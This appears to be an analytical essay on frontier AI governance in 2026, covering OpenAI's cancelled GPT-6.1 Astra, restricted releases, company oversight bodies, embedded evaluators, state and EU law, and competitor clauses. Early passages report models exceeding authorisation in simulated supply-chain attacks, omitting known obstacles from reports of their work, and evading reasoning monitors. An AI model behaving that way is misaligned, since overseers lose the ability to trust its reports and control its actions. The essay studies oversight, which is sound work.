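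Even a perfect score on that test wouldn't have been conclusive. Mint also reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than Sol in simulations to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on. The model that OpenAI released in September therefore also had a problem with authorisation, at least under some conditions, and may differ less from the cancelled model than the decisions to release one and cancel the other suggest.

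OpenAI still upgraded Sol, its cheaper model, to GPT-6.1 at its developer conference the day after the news broke, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reported that OpenAI would also keep the base model, the product of pretraining before later training shapes its behaviour. It would use that base for later versions of GPT-6 and apply reinforcement learning that rewards the right behaviour.

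OpenAI lost none of its pretraining work when it cancelled GPT-6.1, so the cancellation was a much smaller setback than it sounds. GPT-6.2 Astra, presumably built on the same base, came out on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation became public. OpenAI now cites GPT-6.1 as a case of holding a model back when it needs more time, which sounds more like a postponement than a cancellation.

The replacement did not clearly fix the problem. In the system card, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI rates the new models as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Honest reporting was one of the two areas where GPT-6.1 had failed. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi argues that similar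 scores are a bad sign because tests become more misleading as models improve. The new model may still be much better than GPT-6.1, but OpenAI's comparisons here are only with GPT-6 Astra.

I would be a mistake to count the whole cancellation as a sacrifice for safety.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, since business customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misdescribes the result. But it gave up a planned launch while competing hard with Anthropic for those customers, and a company that cared only about its schedule could have shipped the model with a warning.

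Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown.

### What a restricted release costs

A commitment to restrict a release is easier to keep than a commitment to stop entirely, because the company still earns money from the model and learns how people use it. The model can also do some good while access is restricted. OpenAI says its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's developer, classed as high severity, and Mozilla has begun releasing fixes. The model also helped write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. CNA reported that 588 of these flaws were previously unknown.

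OpenAI's own researchers got these results, so they don't strictly depend on outside access. But vetted customers can run similar searches on systems that OpenAI can't see, and get a head start on attackers. The vetting has to work, because anyone who stole those exploits before the fixes reached users could do serious damage with them.

Restricting a release can still reduce a developer's lead over competitors. In an October post on X, quoted by Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is his own estimate, and he has an interest in making the sacrifice look large. But the hold lasted more than twice as long as the six-week delay to pretraining.

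### The model inside the company

While Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public, its own staff could still use it. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, described this kind of restraint in response to Amodei's September essay. He said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If companies do only that, the public gets weaker models while developers use the strongest ones to build their successors.

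Outsiders also learn little about internal deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more than 70 pages long, but its section on the subject takes up less than one.

Developers can also restrict internal use, but that takes a separate decision. In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and limited its use while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. He did not name the model in the passage Johnson quotes.

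### Safety restriction or product tier

Software companies have long given some customers early access and charged more for better versions, so a safety restriction can look like an ordinary commercial one from outside. To tell them apart, it helps to know whether any customer could pay to get past the restriction and what would lead the developer to loosen it.

| Restriction | Open to any paying customer? | What loosens it |
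|---|---|---|
| Astra's staggered launch in September | Yes, for the listed plans within days | A rollout schedule |
| Astra's block on creating exploits | No | Trusted status in Daybreak |
| GPT-6 Cyber for selected customers | No | Approval, then a rollout over several weeks |
| Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations | No | Vetting |
| Anthropic's pause on some general releases | No | Better misuse classifiers |

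The staggered launch looks like an ordinary product rollout. The others are real restrictions, since customers can't avoid them by buying a $200 subscription. Only Anthropic's pause is openly conditional on a safeguard improving. Vetting assesses the customer, so it helps prevent misuse but provides little evidence of whether the model itself is safe.

OpenAI's next launch supports this reading of the September one. GPT-6.2 Astra is also rated Critical for cybersecurity, and OpenAI released it to Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers on the first day, according to Webtekno. OpenAI may have skipped the early stage because two months of experience with Astra had made it more confident. But it cut Astra's standard price by 20% and reserved a faster mode for some of the more expensive plans, so the differences in access that most subscribers could see were commercial.

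## Company boards, outside evaluators and law as enforcers

Anthropic judges its own product when it decides whether its misuse classifiers are good enough, and so does OpenAI when it decides whether a model stays within its authorised scope. Their commitments would be more credible if a person or committee with less to gain from a release could see enough evidence to notice a problem and had the power to block the release. That power would be worth little if the people who want the release could reverse the decision.

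Both companies have internal bodies that could do part of this job. In the last two rows, "marginal risk" means the risk a model adds to the risk other developers' models already create.

| Body | What it sees | What it can stop | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Test results and evidence on safeguards | Nothing, because it only recommends | OpenAI's leadership |
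| OpenAI's leadership | The group's advice and the evidence behind it | Training, internal deployment and release | The board |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Safety processes, leadership's decisions and any reports it asks for | Release | The OpenAI Foundation's board, to which it belongs |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The full Risk Report and internal comments on it | Training, internal deployment and release | The board |
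| Anthropic's board | The Risk Report, usually after the executives approve it | Changes to the policy, and plans that rest largely on marginal risk | Shareholders and the Trust, by replacing directors |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same report, plus regular briefings | Plans that rest largely on marginal risk | A large majority of shareholders, under the 2023 terms |

### OpenAI's safety committee and its 2025 undertakings

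OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, but under the Preparedness Framework the board can reverse the leadership's decision. The Safety and Security Committee can review such decisions and demand reports. It is a committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

The committee's legal position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI had started as a charity, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware had a say in the change. They let it proceed after OpenAI made written commitments, which appear in a memorandum of understanding with California and in Delaware's statement of no objection.

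Under these terms, the committee can require safeguards and can even halt a release that OpenAI's own thresholds would permit. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI can rewrite its Preparedness Framework whenever it wants, but it would have to answer to two attorneys general if it broke these promises. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

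The undertakings specifically allow the committee to halt a release. Its power to require safeguards, read broadly, might also let it stop training or internal use, but the wording is open to dispute. The committee also has close ties to the people it checks. When the new structure began, its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sat only on the Foundation's board, but every other Foundation director also sat on the company's board. OpenAI undertook that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, would not be on the company's board.

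Even a powerful committee depends on information that comes mostly from management and staff. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to the committee and two other oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak openly. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason for the dismissals was that the researchers had improperly shared information in connection with outside safety work. The researchers believe they acted within their jobs and the company's norms. Whoever is right, employees who don't know what they may tell outsiders will probably tell them less.

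According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit research lab will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests and send the committee its complete findings. Transluce can also take complaints about access directly to the committee, so OpenAI's executives can't keep those disputes from the committee.

### Anthropic's executives, board and Trust

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and decide whether training or deployment plans that depend on it can go ahead. The officer is an employee who carries out the Responsible Scaling Policy. The officer's duties include approving development and deployment decisions, checking major contracts, making sure safety work has enough resources, interpreting unclear passages of the policy, proposing changes to it and receiving reports of violations.

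Anthropic's policy gives one officer a lot of authority, and that officer may have to rule on a doubtful case under a policy they helped to write. Anthropic reduces the danger by letting staff report to at least one other executive, and to a board member when the complaint concerns the officer. Staff can report anonymously, and the board gets a quarterly update on all such reports. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

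Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive a Risk Report after the executives have approved it. Anthropic created the Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to help keep it to its mission, and the Trust can choose a majority of the company's directors. The board and the Trust must both explicitly approve a decision to go ahead if marginal risk plays a "major role" in it, meaning that Anthropic argues its model adds relatively little to existing dangers. A company under competitive pressure will find that argument tempting, so requiring more approval makes sense. But the executives prepare the case, and they may also decide whether the argument plays a major role in it.

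Since April 2026, Anthropic has had to brief the Trust regularly, get its approval for the choice of outside reviewers, and arrange an outside review of a Risk Report whenever the Trust requests one. The Trust can therefore get a review even if executives don't want one. But the policy gives it no general power to stop the model if the review's findings are alarming. It would have to act through the directors it chooses.

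The Trust's own position may not be secure either, because Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The company has since listed its shares, and the terms may have changed.

### What a Risk Report contains and who reviews it

A Risk Report covers Anthropic's models and activities as a whole. It includes all publicly available models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research than those in earlier reports. Any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research is automatically included.

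For each way a model might cause a catastrophe, Anthropic describes its evidence, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. It then assesses the overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. It has promised to acknowledge a significant risk even when it believes its model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. If it uses that belief to justify going ahead while the risk from the whole industry is high, it must also compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

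In each report, Anthropic must also disclose important changes in its safeguards since the previous one and reconsider any decisions it made in that period to deploy riskier models internally. This is valuable because outsiders otherwise learn little about internal deployment, although the explanation may come months after staff began using the model.

A report on a model past the threshold for automated AI research must undergo outside review if it is heavily redacted. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each declare that the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions, so no single one of them can block that finding. At least 200 employees also read the full text and can object if too much is redacted.

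Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and their success must not depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. They assess the reasoning, recommend ways to reduce the risk and comment on whether the redactions are reasonable. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish their criticism.

The review is weaker because executives approve the report before the reviewers' comments are due. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for their public comments 30 days after that, so the comments can arrive up to 37 days after the board receives the report. Anthropic says it will try to complete outside reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report, and that it may later require this. For now, reviewers can't delay a decision, though their public comments can embarrass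 the company into changing it.

METR's review of the August report suggests that embarrassment has some value in enforcement. METR publicly disputed how Anthropic had presented its pace of research, even though outside review wasn't automatically required yet. Because Anthropic declared in November that it had met the research threshold, outside review should be compulsory for its next heavily redacted report. However, the wording of the rule may leave a loophole. It applies when a "model" crosses the threshold, and the declaration relied partly on models that Anthropic had yet to build.

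### The September pledges of employee-like access

A reviewer who reads a company's report can find weak arguments but may never learn about evidence the company left out. An embedded evaluator, an independent assessor who works inside the company with close to an employee's access, is more likely to find it. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that tests through a model's public interface miss many risks because these depend on how the developer uses and controls the model internally. An embedded evaluator can also follow up an unexpected finding without negotiating for each new document.

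Companies had already given outsiders some access of this kind. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies shared with METR their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and information about how they monitored AI use. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which confidential details it could publish.

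The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in showed how much evaluators can miss in a short visit. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

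In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. As the first step, he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators with employee-like access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match this.

By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei. But thezvi concluded in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the developers had not provided the full access they promised. He thought that even a well-meaning company finds such access expensive and annoying to provide because it has to protect its intellectual property.

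### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table gives the main terms. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved partway through training.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Cannot freely publish what employees say |
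| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records | Only one run in the first phase |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |

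Among outside evaluators working inside AI developers, Apollo Research has the largest presence whose size is known. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. If they all work there full time, that comes to roughly 500 working days, compared with at most 18 for the three people who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. The Apollo team aims to find out whether training rewards models for undermining human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

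METR's scope is narrower, but it can choose its own priorities within the training run and design its own experiments. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, though they have not yet settled what it will cover.

Goodfire looks more like a contractor. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it answers, and will help OpenAI find and correct unwanted behaviour. It also plans to publish findings. Its work may make OpenAI's models safer, but a company that helps fix a model is less suited to judging it.

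OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This is a useful protection, although readers might learn only that an important fact exists.

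Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, and it will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI declined. The pilot's ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. OpenAI has good reasons to keep some technical details secret, but the Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test. The safety committee will see Transluce's findings about such models, but the public will not.

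### How far the agreements fall short

The assessors and the critics agree that this is not employee-level access. Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the first phase of METR's work is also less extensive than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Employees can point out problems that an outsider would never think to ask about. At OpenAI, if someone without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation, which may well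 deter employees from reporting something embarrassing.

Mother Jones objected that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate, and in many cases approves the individual assessors and chooses which staff they can speak to. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support most of this criticism. However, Transluce describes the approval of its staff more narrowly, as a check for security problems, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest.

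A month earlier, Korbak and colleagues had urged OpenAI in a letter to keep Altman's promise and not to use their dismissal as an excuse to give outside auditors less access. After the November announcement, all three said OpenAI was retreating from the promise, as thezvi recounts.

OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to additional staff. A gradual start is reasonable, since each outsider with access to model weights or unreleased research adds a risk of leaks, and some next steps are already planned. Transluce expects to return in early 2027 for about eight weeks with broader access, including information about how test results affect release decisions. But Altman had promised employee-like access without mentioning a trial period, and OpenAI should have said that the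 first phase would not provide it.

A larger gap is that none of the assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out. An assessor could find that a model behaves well without learning that the company skipped a required review. GovAI recommends that embedded assessments cover the security controls and permissions of AI agents as well as monitoring and alignment. It also recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least quarterly, whereas Apollo and Transluce are at OpenAI for fixed periods.

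The published agreements also give the assessors no power to delay a model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned in September that such assessments "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions. OpenAI could give the findings more weight without giving outsiders a veto, for example by requiring the senior leaders who approve a training run to respond to them in writing before the run continues, as its September guidelines require a response to the internal dissent report.

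### Laws that make companies follow their own frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some of these voluntary promises into legal duties. Its main requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and explain any significant change within 30 days. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of how they assess the risks of using their models internally.

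The company has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. California therefore gets some information about internal deployment, but the law gives it no power to approve a model or block its release. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. By TIME's estimate, delaying the first Claude probably cost Anthropic more than a thousand times as much, so a company won't delay a release just to avoid the fine.

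A law that holds developers to their own safety frameworks can reward weak promises over more useful ones. Suppose two developers find that their monitoring catches 90% of staged attacks. One promised in its framework to reach 95% before internal use, so it breaks the law and faces a penalty if it goes ahead. The other promised only "appropriate" monitoring and can argue that 90% is appropriate.

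SB 53 partly limits this problem. The framework has to explain how the company sets its thresholds, applies safeguards and manages the risks from internal use, so it can't be empty. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. But the law sets no minimum standard for the thresholds or safeguards.

Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the document they write for regulators. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. thezvi takes this as evidence that a company will submit one document for the law and write another "for real". Anthropic says it keeps the documents separate because they define risk differently. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or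 cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident, while Anthropic's policy concentrates on much larger dangers, such as threats to human existence. Even if that is the reason, having two documents makes it easier to keep the legal obligations modest.

New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and repeat violations can bring penalties of up to $3 million. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of what their frameworks said. The final law follows California's approach and omits that prohibition.

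### Authorities that can check or stop a model

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators more power and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. Developers can show compliance by following a Code of Practice published in July 2025. Under the code's safety chapter, a developer proceeds with development, release or use only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must take measures such as restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market.

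The developer still writes the criteria for an acceptable risk, so the Code shares a weakness with SB 53. Unlike SB 53, EU law lets the European Commission demand documents, test a model itself and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. The Commission can also order the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, which is large enough to affect a release decision.

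The Code is voluntary. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act in some other way. The Commission can keep a model off the European market, but it would have more trouble stopping an American company from training or using one in the United States.

Illinois has chosen independent audits. An auditor can catch a company that misreports its compliance, which might otherwise take a whistleblower. But if the auditor has only the company's framework to check against, vaguely worded commitments will still be hard to breach.

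The US government can interrupt access to a model without a general licensing system. In June 2026, soon after Claude Fable 5's release, it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although Congress had not given any agency a general power to approve or block frontier models. Acting case by case lets a government respond quickly to an emergency, but the suspension gave other developers no published safety standard, so they can't know in advance which safeguards to build.

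### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The Accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it faces no legal penalty.

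The Accord may still have influenced OpenAI. According to ITPro, the company said its November assessments supported its commitments under the Accord. thezvi found that plausible but noted that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's much stronger pledge of 12 September. A voluntary agreement can raise the standard for companies that had promised nothing, as this one may for some of the other signatories, while giving a company that had promised more an easier standard to meet.

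Karpf (2026) had already questioned in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should police itself at all. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position may sincerely want slower progress and still prefer rules that suit it. Amodei accepts part of the objection, and wrote in his November essay that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

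### The proposals of 30 November 2026

Amodei's essay outlines a law that would apply only to companies at the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes its five principles in detail.

| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as at release, and reports of serious incidents |
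| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with regulators able to block training, internal use or release |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access for outside evaluators at every frontier company, as in bank supervision |
| A limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help to build its successors, except for safety work |
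| Pacing | Capability thresholds that a company may not pass without matching improvements in safety |

Giving a qualified agency the power to block training, internal use and release would fill the largest gap that SB 53 leaves. The agency could also extend the wait before a model helps build its successors, which would be much stricter than Anthropic's own 14-day trial.

Amodei prefers to pace AI development with capability thresholds rather than limits on computing power. An agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, would set the thresholds. He doesn't propose specific ones, so the agency would have to decide which abilities matter and how much improvement in safety is enough. Developers have struggled with the same questions in their own frameworks, and an agency would need skilled staff and good access to do better.

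Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he does not want compliance with the new law to protect a company from lawsuits. Keeping companies liable would give them less reason to make weak promises, because a developer with a vague framework might satisfy the regulator but could still have to pay damages if it failed to take reasonable care.

thezvi supports both points but doubts that requirements for reports and tests would have much force by themselves. He worries that a company such as xAI or Meta could write a risk report that meets the legal requirements and reveals little. Independent audits would help, he argues, but only if someone decides who the auditors are and what counts as good enough. The power to block a model matters more here than another report, because a regulator with that power can refuse to let a company proceed on poor evidence.

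Other critics think this approach is too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress from Texas, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The bill would remove the need to judge whether safeguards for a superintelligent system are adequate, but the government would still have to define superintelligence and recognise it before a company built it.

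Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also proposed limits tied to thresholds. OpenAI plans to base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, which makes its proposal more specific than Amodei's pacing principle. But a regulator that adopted this measure would first need its own way to calculate perplexity.

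## Exceptions for competition and rewritten commitments

A law can set the same limit for every developer, but a company that limits only itself may fall behind rivals that don't. Anthropic and OpenAI both anticipated this and wrote competitor clauses, which let a developer relax or strengthen its safeguards depending on what rivals do. Anthropic began with an exception for emergencies, widened it a year later, and in 2026 dropped the commitment it applied to.

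### Anthropic's exception from 2023 to 2026

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing training or delaying releases whenever its models advanced faster than its safeguards. Anthropic also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could pause if necessary. The one exception was for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions substantially if its own AI could help with the defence. It would consult governments first and explain its reasons publicly as far as possible.

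An ordinary competitor with weak safeguards did not justify an exception. Anthropic allowed that a model might need less protection if dangerous information became widely available elsewhere, but a footnote excluded information available from other companies' language models. Anthropic said this was to avoid a "race to the bottom".

Williams and Freund point out that the second version, from October 2024, widened the exception. It now applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger, so it might lower its required safeguards. In return, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Few developers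 will ever resemble a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe, but several companies could plausibly pass a threshold with weaker safeguards than Anthropic's.

This clause was in a footnote. Anthropic wrote in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that it was "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. In it, Anthropic separated what it planned to do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do.

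| Version | Starting point | How competition changes it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause if safeguards are late | Anthropic may loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency |
| October 2024 | Pause if safeguards are late | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival reaches or nears a threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2026 | Proceed with the safeguards Anthropic plans for itself | Anthropic will delay if it has a significant lead, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards that it can't yet match |

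Existing safeguards stayed in place, so the change mainly affects future models. Under the old policy, for example, a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress would have required security against theft by state-level attackers. That standard is now only a recommendation to the industry.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Version 3.0 commits Anthropic to delay in two cases, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automated research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close to having one. Anthropic will then delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models can make that argument themselves.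 Anthropic will then delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard if it is better than Anthropic's own and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, but the company won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

Neither commitment to delay applies if even one company with weak safeguards is close behind Anthropic, which is the case Anthropic worries about most. The first commitment became relevant in November 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had met the research threshold. But it applies only if no competitor will reach the threshold "soon", a term the policy doesn't define, and Amodei thinks the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

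In other cases, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

### OpenAI's conditions for lowering its safeguards

OpenAI kept its requirements in April 2025 and attached conditions to relaxing them. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, whereas Anthropic's 2024 clause could apply when a rival was merely about to pass a threshold. OpenAI must then meet three conditions:

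- The adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support this claim.

The third condition sets a minimum, but that minimum depends on the least careful rival. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 80%. OpenAI could drop to 81% and still be more protective than the rival. If every other developer had the same clause, they could all end up just above 80%. The first condition should prevent this, but OpenAI judges for itself what counts as a meaningful increase.

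Rivals can affect OpenAI's decisions even when it doesn't invoke this clause. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when deciding whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI could therefore give some weight to a competitor's weak safeguards in an ordinary review, and the framework doesn't clearly require it to acknowledge this publicly.

### The argument for proceeding as a game

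Anthropic justified version 3.0 as a response to a collective action problem, in which everyone ends up worse off when each party acts sensibly on its own. The company argues that if one developer pauses while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and influence the field.

A game with two developers shows how this works. Each can hold back a dangerous model or proceed with it. Developer A's payoff comes first, and higher numbers are better.

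| | B holds | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A proceeds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds, A gets 4 by proceeding and 3 by holding. If B proceeds, A gets 1 by proceeding and 0 by holding. Proceeding is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, they both proceed and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both held.

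The concern that competition can weaken safety predates AI developers' safety frameworks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team can improve its chance of winning by skimping on safety, and the danger could grow with more teams or more hostility between them. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that competition could lead companies to underinvest in safety, and examines ways to make cooperation more likely.

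The conclusion depends heavily on the value of 0 assigned to holding alone. If a lone pause alarmed governments enough to bring in regulation, that value might be 2. A would then do better to hold when B proceeds, so proceeding would no longer be dominant. Much of the argument over Anthropic's decision is about which value is more accurate.

The payoffs also describe what is good for each developer, whereas Anthropic claims that one developer pausing alone could leave the world less safe. This may be true, but it doesn't follow from the game, and a company that expects to profit from proceeding has a reason to believe it.

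### Promises that depend on each other

Now suppose each developer promises to hold only for as long as the other does. If A breaks the promise, B doesn't notice immediately. Let d be the share of the period that passes before B sees the breach and proceeds as well. A gets 4 during that share and 1 for the rest:

payoff from breaking the promise = 4d + 1 × (1 − d) = 1 + 3d

Keeping the promise is worth 3, so mutual holding is stable when 1 + 3d is below 3, or equivalently when d is below two thirds.

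Mutual proceeding is stable too. If B is going to proceed anyway, a promise to hold gives A nothing until A notices, then 1 for the rest of the period, or 1 − d in total. Proceeding from the start would have given A the full 1. A should therefore make the promise only if it is confident enough that B will keep its own. If that probability is p, A does better to promise when:

3p + (1 − p)(1 − d) > p(1 + 3d) + (1 − p)

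This simplifies to p > d ÷ (2 − 2d).

| Share of the period before a breach is seen | Payoff from breaking the promise | Payoff from promising when the other proceeds | Confidence needed to promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 0.9 | More than 6% |
| 25% | 1.75 | 0.75 | More than 17% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 0.5 | More than 50% |
| 80% | 3.4 | 0.2 | No level is enough |

Quick verification therefore removes the gain from cheating and lets a developer that doesn't much trust its rival make the promise at little risk. But it can't make both developers start holding, because each still needs some reason to expect the other to hold, such as a public agreement that begins on the same day for both.

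A short hold needs faster verification than a long one. Two developers that agree to a 12-month hold have to detect a breach within eight months, but if the hold is six weeks, they have only four weeks.

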